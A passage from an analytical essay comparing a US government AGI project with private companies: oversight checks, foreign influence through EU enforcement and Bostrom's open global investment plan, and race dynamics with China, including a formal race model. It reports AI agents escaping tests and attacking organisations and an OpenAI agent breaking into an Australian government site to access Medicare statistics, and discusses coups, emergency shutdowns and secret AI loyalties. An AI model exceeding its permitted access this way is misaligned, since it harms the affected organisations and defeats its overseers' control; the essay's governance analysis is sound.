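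Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They doubt that the benefits would make up for this, partly because the government could help several companies secure their models or require them to. They might change their minds if, for example, there were evidence that only a single project could be secure enough, or a convincing way to prevent it from staging a coup. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want) below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power if a single project reduced that risk.

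Most of this argument depends on how many projects there are, not on who controls them. A merger under a private board would also remove the rivals and could narrow access just as much, while competing companies under government direction would still have experts who could examine one another's work. So the note is mainly an argument against the merged project that Aschenbrenner predicts, rather than a general argument for companies over governments.

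The worry about ties to the government depends more on state command than on having a single project. A president who directed four companies would have close ties to all of them, and they might be reluctant to expose something he had ordered. Keeping several projects would therefore remove only part of the danger.

A project's design could also limit its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project might only train and safety-test models, then share slightly less advanced versions with private companies that would adapt and sell them. The law could bar the project from making money, lobbying politicians or investing in the media. The ban on making money would also keep it dependent on Congress for funds. But they warn that these limits would be easier to reverse than competition, because a project that broke them would not lose customers to a rival. They have not seen a design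 they consider nearly robust enough. They believe the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### When both the company and the government must agree

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks there may at least be potential for more oversight if private companies develop AGI, because they could provide an additional check. He favours regulated companies whose shares are open to buyers worldwide, an arrangement he says has something of a "dual veto" structure. The company and its host government would both have to approve what the project did, whereas a government running the project itself would need only its own approval.

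The dual veto works only if the company and the government are independent of each other. An AI company under the kind of pressure Trump put on Intel would have little veto power. Anthropic did resist the Pentagon, but it could veto only uses of its own model, not the armed forces' use of AI in general.

Voters would not hold the company's veto either, because it would belong to executives and shareholders. They could block a decision most citizens wanted, or join the president in one most citizens would hate. The dual veto therefore gives some protection against a government acting alone, but it gives the public no new way to correct a decision that both the company and the president have approved.

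Comparing the two systems in general may also be less useful than looking at who would run them. Another commenter asked whether measures of corruption could show if companies are more corrupt than governments. Bostrom doubted that academic research on corruption would help much. He thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to lead AI companies or a government project in the coming years. This gives most citizens a reason to want checks that would still work if an untrustworthy person were in charge.

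### Fewer checks on a chief executive

A supporter of state command can accept all these worries and reply that a company's chief executive faces even fewer checks. He doesn't need Senate confirmation, and no inspector general can demand his records. Gladstone's report says concentrated power is as much of a problem for private companies as for a national project. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that its board's function was to "pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Gladstone thinks this level of oversight would be fine for an ordinary software company, but not for one trying to build superintelligence.

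This reply is right about checks within the organisation, but a company faces more outside checks. Rivals can hire its unhappy employees, customers can leave, and its own government can step in. A chief executive may therefore have more freedom inside his company than a project director would have inside an agency, but less power over the rest of the country.

Outside checks are unlikely to stop a company in time if the government doesn't know what the company has built. In 2025, Gladstone found that the US government did not know enough about what the most advanced American models could do. If a company secretly developed superintelligence and its chief executive controlled it, the government's greater force might no longer be enough to stop the executive.

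Regulation could reduce that danger without putting the government in command. Forethought suggests that outside overseers could watch how the leading developer trains and uses its AI. The law could also require that developer to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead. Citizens might reasonably trust a company under rules like these more than a secret state project that nobody inspected. They would have much less reason to trust a closely held company with no regulator, and would probably be better off with a state project that had strong inspectors.

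### Safeguards for a state project

Several writers have proposed ways to make a state project easier to control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that Congress create a board of civilian technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a more powerful model or using one internally. Congress could model it on the existing Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The project's staff would have to present evidence of safety at fixed points in a model's development and could continue only if a supermajority of the new board agreed.

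This would be much stronger than anything the atomic scientists had. The Interim Committee took advice from a panel of four physicists, but the physicists were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan, but their petition did not change the decision.

The paper also suggests a special inspector general with the technical knowledge that ordinary inspectors lack. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress every six months, and each report must become public within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. If the same requirement applied to the AGI project, voters would have something to judge it by, but the secret parts might well include the information they most needed, such as what the AI could do.

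Project staff would have a channel for raising objections anonymously. A representative could argue a dissenter's case before a panel, ideally including experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and the dissenter could appeal. Current law might not protect people who used the channel, so Congress would probably have to change the law. The project should also limit how much AI could speed up its research. If work went 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

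These measures would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent abuse of power. The paper deliberately limits the board to technical safety, leaves decisions about how to use AI to other officials, and treats the concentration of power as outside its scope. The board could stop a dangerous training run, but it would have no authority to stop a president from using a safe and obedient AGI against political opponents. The paper recommends preparing for a coup attempt from inside the project, perhaps with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But the armed forces could stop a coup only if they opposed it and the plotters' AI could not defeat them.

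Gladstone deals more directly with who gives the orders. It asks how many people should have to independently approve a major decision, and how to test whether any of them are acting under duress or foreign influence. It also looks for a way to validate instructions before they reach the AI, since someone can ask an AI to do almost anything, whereas a nuclear officer can choose little more than a target and whether to launch. It recommends that nobody be able to use a very persuasive AI alone, and that overseers talk directly to the researchers, who would have a legal duty to report problems.

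Gladstone leaves many of these questions open, including how many people should approve a decision. Their independence would matter as much as their number. If the president had appointed all of them and could dismiss them at will, requiring ten approvals might give little more protection than requiring one. Inspectors face the same problem. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. Both safeguards would be stronger if the president needed someone else's agreement to dismiss the people involved.

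*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends making AI systems refuse to help with a coup. This could replace some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide when they refuse illegal orders. But citizens would have to trust the people who trained the AI, and outside experts would have to check it for secret loyalties.

Another proposal is to make the project much less secret from the start. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that secret, centralized development would put power in a few people's hands and make the public suspicious. They prefer something like the Apollo programme. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost roughly 0.4 percent of national income a year, but civilians ran Apollo in public. An AGI programme on that model would fund several technical approaches and help people across the country use AI, instead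 of concentrating on one weapon.

Chessen and Martell favour openness mainly because it builds public trust, which helps people to adopt AI. Openness would also help voters to control the programme, since they could argue about its budget, aims and failures before an election. Chessen and Martell would limit it, because they also want to protect expensive models from theft. The government could publish test results and the rules its AI follows while keeping the weights secret. Similarly, Truman's committee could have learned a great deal about Hanford without learning how to build a bomb.

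The table compares the checks on three kinds of American AGI project. It assumes that the state project is the only one in the country and has none of the proposed safeguards.

| Check | Closely held firm | Regulated firm | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the person in charge | The board, if the founders have not kept control | The board, with possible pressure from a regulator | The president at any time, but voters only by replacing the president |
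| Who can see inside | Managers, and investors if they have negotiated access | Regulators and auditors as well | Officials with clearance and a few members of Congress |
| What the public learns | What the firm publishes or employees leak | Any safety and incident reports the law requires | What the government does not classify |
| Who can cut off the money | Investors and customers | Investors and customers | Congress, unless the project earns its own income |
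| Whether rivals can expose it | Yes, if they are close behind | Yes, if they are close behind | No domestic rival exists |
| What courts can do | Hear cases from people it harms | Hear those cases and enforce regulations | Hear some cases, though the government may withhold secret evidence |
| What employees can do | Resign or speak out, with uncertain legal protection | Report to a regulator | Report to an inspector, but risk prosecution for revealing secrets |
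| Whether a stronger domestic authority stands above it | Yes, the government | Yes, the government | No |

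## What people in other countries lose or gain

Elections, Senate hearings and inspectors general might help Americans control an AGI project run by the US government, but they would do nothing for the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. Although foreigners did not elect the heads of American AI companies either, they have some ways to influence those companies, and a government takeover would remove most of them.

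### How foreigners can influence an AI company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists several ways foreign governments could influence an American AGI company. They can buy shares, which may carry votes. They can regulate the AI that the company sells in their territory and shut the company out if it breaks local law. If they hold shares in a public benefit corporation, they can sue it in American courts for neglecting its public purpose. They can pressure the United States government, invoke any international agreements it has signed and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own soil. Individuals can also buy shares, refuse to buy the company's products or refuse to work for it.

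Most of these methods work because the company wants something from abroad, such as customers, capital or a site for a data centre. A defence project would get its money from taxpayers and probably keep its equipment at home, so it would have much less reason to care what foreigners thought.

| Means of influence | Over a private company | Over a foreign state's defence project |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Votes in proportion to money, if the founders have not kept control | None if the state owns the project, and restricted votes if it hires a listed contractor |
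| Purchases | Customers can leave | Very little, unless the project sells services abroad |
| Local regulation and market access | Regulators can demand information, impose fines or close the market | Almost none if the project sells nothing there |
| Hearings and lawsuits | The company often has commercial reasons to appear, and courts can hear claims | The state can refuse to appear, and generally has immunity for military acts |
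| Assets on foreign territory | The local government can seize them | None if the project keeps everything at home |
| Diplomacy | Indirect, through the host government | Direct, and the main means left |
| Essential supplies | A few countries can withhold them | The same few countries can withhold them |

Foreigners could keep their shares if the project took the form of a defence contract, but the shares might not give them much say. Bostrom points out that the United States already reviews foreign investment in its defence contractors. It can block a foreign buyer from acquiring control or, sometimes, a large minority stake. It can also cap foreign ownership and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. A Japanese pension fund might therefore keep collecting dividends from an AGI contractor after losing any say in what it built.

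If a government took over an AGI project, the other countries that could still influence it would mostly be powerful ones. Forethought suggests that they might threaten war, or threaten to withhold components essential for making chips, to get access to the project's model weights. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold components, because a Dutch company builds the most advanced chip-making machines and a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, but Indonesia could not. Close allies might also gain something, since a government, unlike a company, can sign a treaty about its project.

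### Europe's powers since August 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any foreign authority over American AI companies. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

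Elected members of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states passed the Act. A voter in Belgium therefore has some influence, though very indirect, over rules that bind a company in San Francisco.

The Commission began using its powers within weeks, when its AI Office sent companies their first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says some questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Other questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

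By October the Commission was asking about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of enforcement. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

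These powers are weaker in practice than in law. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Act may also have a large gap. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a company could develop AGI and use it internally for a long time before Europe had much power over it.

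European regulators would have less power over an American defence project than over a private one. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the project ran its AGI in the United States for American agencies, the EU would also have no product on its market to restrict and no turnover on which to base a fine. The exemption would not cover a civilian version sold in Europe, so the Commission could still regulate that, but by then American officials would already have decided what the AGI obeyed.

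Europe's present influence also does little for most of the world. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich enough to be valuable customers. A country with a small market can pass the same law, but a company that dislikes it can leave without losing much revenue.

### OpenAI before an Australian hearing

Australia had no comparable law when, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent based on an unreleased model got into a government website and accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and e-mailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September. It said the agent had accessed no personal health records. Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to it in person on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite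 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

The hearing gave Australians some accountability. Elected members of several parties questioned a senior executive in public and got an explanation for the delay. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised the company would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. He also said it was monitoring models in training in real time, which had helped it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

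Australians learned about the June breach only because OpenAI told their government. Kwon agreed that officials might not have discovered it otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee had no power to make Altman fly to Sydney or to dismiss him.

The Australian government announced its response on 10 November. The new rules are less settled than The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests. One official recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.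 The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty for it, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

If the agent had belonged to an American defence project, Australians might have got even less. Officials in Washington could have classified the incident. Since Australia is a close ally, they might have told its government privately, perhaps to avoid looking like spies, but the Australian public might never have heard about it. A parliamentary committee could have invited an American general to explain, but he would have had little reason to come. OpenAI had a good reason, because it wants to do business in Australia and the government was considering new rules. But the Australian government is also keen to attract investment from American AI companies, so it may not want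 to treat them too harshly.

### Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership

Foreigners would have more influence over AGI companies if they owned voting shares in them. Under Bostrom's plan, open global investment (OGI), investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in regulated AGI companies. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles OGI, so one practical implication is to resist nationalization.

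In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds and states, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The United States government still regulates the company and can stop it from releasing a dangerous product, but promises not to nationalize it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other versions have several companies or a different host country. Bostrom intends all of them for the period before superintelligence and expects the world to need something else afterwards.

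He also suggests ways to make the promises harder to break. The company could put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the US government broke its promises. More ambitiously, a group of countries could each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the data centres in the United States, which would run only while enough messages arrived. A large enough group of foreign governments could then shut down the company's computers by withholding their messages. This would give them a veto, though it is hard to imagine an American president accepting it.

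### Is a national project more unequal than the stock market?

Bostrom denies that a government project would obviously be more representative than a company. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is calculated from a curve of cumulative shares, with everyone in the world ordered from the smallest stake in the project to the largest. The curve shows what share of the total the bottom 10 percent hold, the bottom 20 percent, and so on up to everyone. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is *G* = 1 − 2*B*.

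Now suppose that a fraction *p* of humanity holds equal stakes and everyone else has none. The curve stays at zero until it reaches the first stakeholder, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base *p* and height 1, so *B* = *p*/2 and

*G* = 1 − 2(*p*/2) = 1 − *p*.

Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity. If they all had equal control of a national project and foreigners had none, the global Gini coefficient for control would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, an AGI company whose shares were as widely held as stocks in general would be less unequal than the national project.

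The formula also gives a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 if 8 to 10 percent of humanity have equal stakes and everyone else has nothing. Opening the company to the world's investors would therefore be like roughly doubling the 4.2 percent who have a stake in the national project. That is a modest improvement, and control would still be very unequal.

Bostrom generously assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over the national project. He is also generous to OGI, because ownership of a particular AI company could be much more concentrated than ownership of stocks in general. His figure for world stock ownership is a rough estimate, based on financial assets being somewhat more concentrated than other wealth.

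### How much say the shares would give

Selling shares with votes gives influence to people with money rather than to the people AGI will affect most. Bostrom admits that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but asks what the alternative is. They would probably have none in a United States project. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and let them decide how to vote. This would help, but governments of poor countries have more urgent uses for their money.

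Even people who do own shares often don't vote them. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also decide for people who delegated power to them. But a worker whose employer chose her pension fund may not have chosen the asset manager, and she can't vote it out.

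The companies also differ in how open they are to public investors. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta sold shares publicly, although a few people controlled the votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Anthropic has since listed, which is closer to what he proposed, but OpenAI is still private. Someone in Indonesia who wants a stake in OpenAI would have to buy shares in a listed company that has invested in it, and would get no vote at OpenAI.

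Founders can sell most of a company and still control it. Bostrom's example includes shares with 1 vote, 10 votes and 1,000 votes, and he would let founders hold some of the 1,000-vote shares. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 percent would carry about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom thinks votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders have an obvious reason to want to keep control.

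Anthropic's seven co-founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes, and it is possible to estimate how much this matters for Bostrom's comparison. Suppose that the world's investors share the other 49.9 percent as unequally as they share stocks in general, with a coefficient *g* of 0.90 to 0.92. Seven people are a negligible fraction of humanity, so the coefficient for votes is

*G* = 1 − 0.499 × (1 − *g*),

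which comes to between 0.95 and 0.96. The founders' block therefore cancels almost all of the advantage over a national project. Even this flatters the company, because seven people who vote together can defeat everyone else. A president with sole command of a national project would have similar power, however, and Bostrom's figure for the United States ignores that as well.

The host government would also keep a great deal of power over the company. Under the dual veto, foreign shareholders would have a small say in the company's veto and none in the government's. Bostrom accepts that the US government might bar the company from selling its best AI abroad, in which case foreign shareholders could be unable to buy the main product of a company they partly own.

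The US government might not keep its promises to shareholders either. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) lists among the main criticisms of the proposal the worry that even the United States cannot credibly promise to leave an AGI company alone. Bostrom replies that investors still want American bonds, so they must expect the country to honour its financial commitments. That is some evidence that shareholders would get their money, but much weaker evidence that a president would let foreigners help decide what a militarily important company did. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the deal with Intel suggest that officials put pressure on companies they consider important to national security.

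OGI also rewards the founders and early investors of AGI companies. Algon reports that Wei Dai thinks these people have increased the risk of human extinction and should not profit from it. Bostrom replies that it might be unfair to punish people financially for following the rules of the time, although governments could tax very large gains more heavily. Those taxes would spread the money more evenly without giving anyone more votes.

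Despite these defects, OGI might give foreigners more voice than a national project that excluded them completely. How much more would depend largely on whether the founders gave up their votes.

### Orders of magnitude

Forethought's note on world government treats the exclusion of foreigners as a smaller problem. It argues that moving from a single ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented tenfold eight times, while moving on to all 8 billion people adds only about one more tenfold increase. Forethought uses this to compare a coalition of democratic countries with a global democracy, but one can easily apply the same count to the United States alone.

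The table gives both measures for three cases, assuming that everyone represented has equal control. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people, which is how many tenfold increases it takes to reach that number from a single ruler.

| Who has control | People represented | Gini coefficient | Orders of magnitude above one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
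| All Americans | About 340 million | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| All humanity | About 8.1 billion | 0 | 9.9 |

Both measures rank the three cases in the same order, but they give very different sizes for the two steps between them. Replacing a sole owner with the American public achieves about 4 percent of the possible improvement by the Gini coefficient and 86 percent by Forethought's count. Including foreigners achieves the rest, which is about 96 percent by the Gini coefficient and 14 percent by Forethought's count.

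The two measures can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders when one policy is risky. Forethought worries that pushing hard for a global democracy could backfire and leave the United States acting alone, perhaps under something like an autocracy. Suppose a campaign for a project representing all humanity has a 50 percent chance of success, but failure would leave one person in charge. The alternative is a national project that all Americans control equally. The campaign's average Gini coefficient is 0.5, much better than the national project's 0.96, but its average on Forethought's count is about 5 orders of magnitude, much worse than the national project's 8.5. Judged by the Gini coefficient, the campaign is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 4 percent, but judged by Forethought's count, the chance has to be above about 86 percent.

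Forethought's count is better suited to Forethought's own question of how to make the long-term future go well. Each additional person probably adds less than the last to the range of moral views in a project, and a hundred million people already hold most of the views that exist. Forethought also points out that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings who matter morally, since most of them are future people, animals or digital minds.

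Counting the people who have a say is much less suitable for deciding who has a right to rule. Giving women the vote roughly doubled the electorate in many countries, a gain of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, but nobody would infer that excluding them was a minor defect in those countries' claim to be democracies. A woman without a vote had the same complaint however many men could vote, and someone in Indonesia could make that complaint about an American AGI project.

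The Gini coefficient has the opposite fault. It barely distinguishes a dictator from a country of 340 million voters, though foreigners would also have good reason to fear a dictator with superintelligence. Legitimacy requires both protection against tyranny and authorisation from the people under the project's power. Forethought's count is a better guide to protection against tyranny, and the proportion of people included is a better guide to authorisation.

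### Can a state project be pure gain?

The foreigner's complaint depends on the principle, which many political philosophers discuss, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The usual objection is that no existing state meets this standard. If that makes a government illegitimate, then every government is illegitimate, and no one can use the principle to choose between a state project and a private one.

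One can reply that the principle applies more strongly when a decision has grave effects that people can't avoid. A tariff may cost a foreign exporter some sales, whereas superintelligence might determine who governs her country. But the objection still leads to a good argument for a state project. If no arrangement gives foreigners a say, their exclusion should not count against one more than another. Citizens would have a say in a government project but not in a private one. In terms of voice, the government project would then dominate the private one, meaning that it would be better for citizens and no worse for anyone else.

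The argument holds only if foreigners have no voice in the private project. This is roughly true of a closely held company that sells little abroad and keeps its data centres at home. It could also become true of a company with many foreign customers if it got so far ahead that it no longer needed their money. A company with superintelligence might ignore the European Commission as easily as a defence project could.

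People in other countries have some power over the leading AI companies in 2026. The European Commission can fine them, Australian legislators can question their executives in public, and foreigners can buy voting shares in some of them. A US government takeover would remove or weaken these powers. It would give 340 million Americans more say, but several billion other people would lose influence that is already weak and unequal. Supporters of a takeover would have to justify that loss. The takeover might still be worthwhile, especially if foreigners would have lost these powers anyway before the most important decisions were made.

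How much influence people in other countries would lose through nationalization depends on when it happens. While companies still need foreign markets, people there have some influence over them and might use it to demand guarantees about what happens later. Once a company no longer needs those markets, people there have little influence left to lose.

Even if people in other countries have as little say in a private project as in a government one, the two may treat them differently. A company that wants to make money has reason to serve an Indonesian customer as well as an American one who pays the same price. A president who answers only to American voters has reason to put them first, perhaps in ways that harm the Indonesian. That reason gets stronger the better American democracy works, so a project could become more dangerous to people elsewhere as it becomes more accountable to Americans.

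Something similar happened in 1858, when Britain took over the government of India from the East India Company. Parliament gained more direct control, so British voters gained some voice, but Indians could not vote for their rulers before or after the change. By the dominance argument, this was an improvement in voice, but it did not give Britain a right to rule India.

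## How a national project changes the race

An American AGI project's mistakes, as well as its decisions, would affect people in other countries. If the project lost control of a superintelligence, the damage would probably spread beyond the United States. How careful the builders are depends partly on race pressure, the incentive to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival might get there first. A country that races therefore puts everyone at risk, including people who had no say in that decision.

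American voters can't authorise that risk on behalf of Brazilians. The usual defence is that the project is necessary because China will build superintelligence anyway, and a Chinese victory would be worse for everyone. Necessity can sometimes justify imposing a risk without consent, as when firefighters demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading. But this defence depends on China being in the race, and it is much weaker if the American project brings China into it. The effect of a national project on the race therefore matters for legitimacy as well as safety.

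### A recommendation to race

The best-known official call for such a project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", a priority status for defence orders. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, a critical response published that week, explains that this would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, and for data centre capacity, AI models and electrical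 transformers. The rating would not let the government seize companies. The commission didn't say who would run the programme or whether the companies would merge.

The published evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". It described Chinese work on AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles, but none of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", a claim the report did not support. Hyperdimensional found no mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project outside the recommendation in the report's nearly 800 pages, and suggested that some commissioners may have inserted it as a test of public reaction.

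The commissioners also received classified briefings, so they may have known something they could not publish. That would explain the gap, but voters would be unable to judge the main reason for a very expensive and dangerous programme.

Hyperdimensional also doubted that the United States would win a race between two state-directed programmes. It cited the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and gather its scattered chips there, but that it had not yet tried. On this view, the race in 2024 favoured the United States partly because China was not organising for it.

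More recent work also suggests that China has different priorities. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the research working group of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how open AI models, which anyone can download, reduce the computing power that Chinese manufacturers need to use AI, and how using AI in factories produces industrial data that other countries lack. China could gain a great deal this way without being first to AGI. Its leaders might still decide to race, and an American crash programme would give them a good reason to.

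### A bigger lead or a faster rival

In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson warn that a single Western project would concentrate power, but they also consider how a merger would affect the race. The clearest effect is domestic. If the American companies became one project, they would no longer compete with each other, so they would have less reason to cut corners.

The benefit of merging companies into a national project might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, since it gives companies a reason to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

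A national project's effect on the race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. A country can slow down without being overtaken only if it is far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up early could therefore reduce racing later, because a larger lead would give the United States more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is most valuable. The main reason to expect a merger to help is that pooling all the West's AI chips should speed up American development.

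But China might merge its own projects in response, and perhaps do it more efficiently. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead and pooling their chips gains them another six. If a Chinese merger gains China eight months, the American lead shrinks to seven months, and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner.

The American project might also gain less than six months, because it would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies and try fewer ideas. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Chinese spies would find one well-guarded project harder to steal from than several companies, but they would also put more effort into it. If they succeeded, much of the American lead would disappear at once.

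Hadshar and Davidson's last point is that if a government creates a project to beat China, its leaders will find it politically hard to announce a pause, even with a comfortable lead. This may be the most serious problem for people outside the US, since an American lead protects them only if the Americans use it to be careful.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests ways to make a pause easier. The project would set risk thresholds in advance, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency stop. Its leaders would keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely. One division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model, and another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement. These precautions are sensible, but some would work only if leaders who had promised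 to win chose to use them.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that a national project's overall effect on racing with China is unclear. Their best guess is that racing "would probably intensify", because China would speed up and try harder to steal the models. That guess might be wrong if China lacked the chips to compete or if the merger of American projects went unusually well.

Much of this analysis is about merging the companies, which could also happen under a private board. Chinese officials would probably find a merged private company alarming, but a government-run project that the Pentagon had funded to obtain a decisive weapon would alarm them more.

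### A model of the race

A simple mathematical model shows how the effects of fewer competitors and more hostility can cancel out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

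The model also includes a measure of how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, the most capable team usually wins, and cutting corners makes little difference.

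Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one of them considers reducing its safety by a small amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI would work with probability *s* in either case and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, because a disaster is then more likely by *ε*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety, the gain equals the cost:

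(*ε*/*µ*) × *se* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is less than *en*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). Otherwise, every team takes complete precautions and the chance is zero.

For example, let *µ* be 1, and suppose that four American companies and one Chinese project compete with an enmity of 0.4. Then *en* is 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the US government merges the four companies and enmity stays the same, *en* falls to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. But suppose the merger turns the race into a contest between two states, each of which thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Then enmity rises to 1, which returns *en* to 2 and the chance of disaster to 50 percent.

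Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then has to be just fast enough to discourage the second from trying to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be safer if its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

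The table gives the probability of disaster in both cases, with *µ* equal to 1. The last column averages over all the leads that could arise by chance.

| Race | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies and one Chinese project | 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
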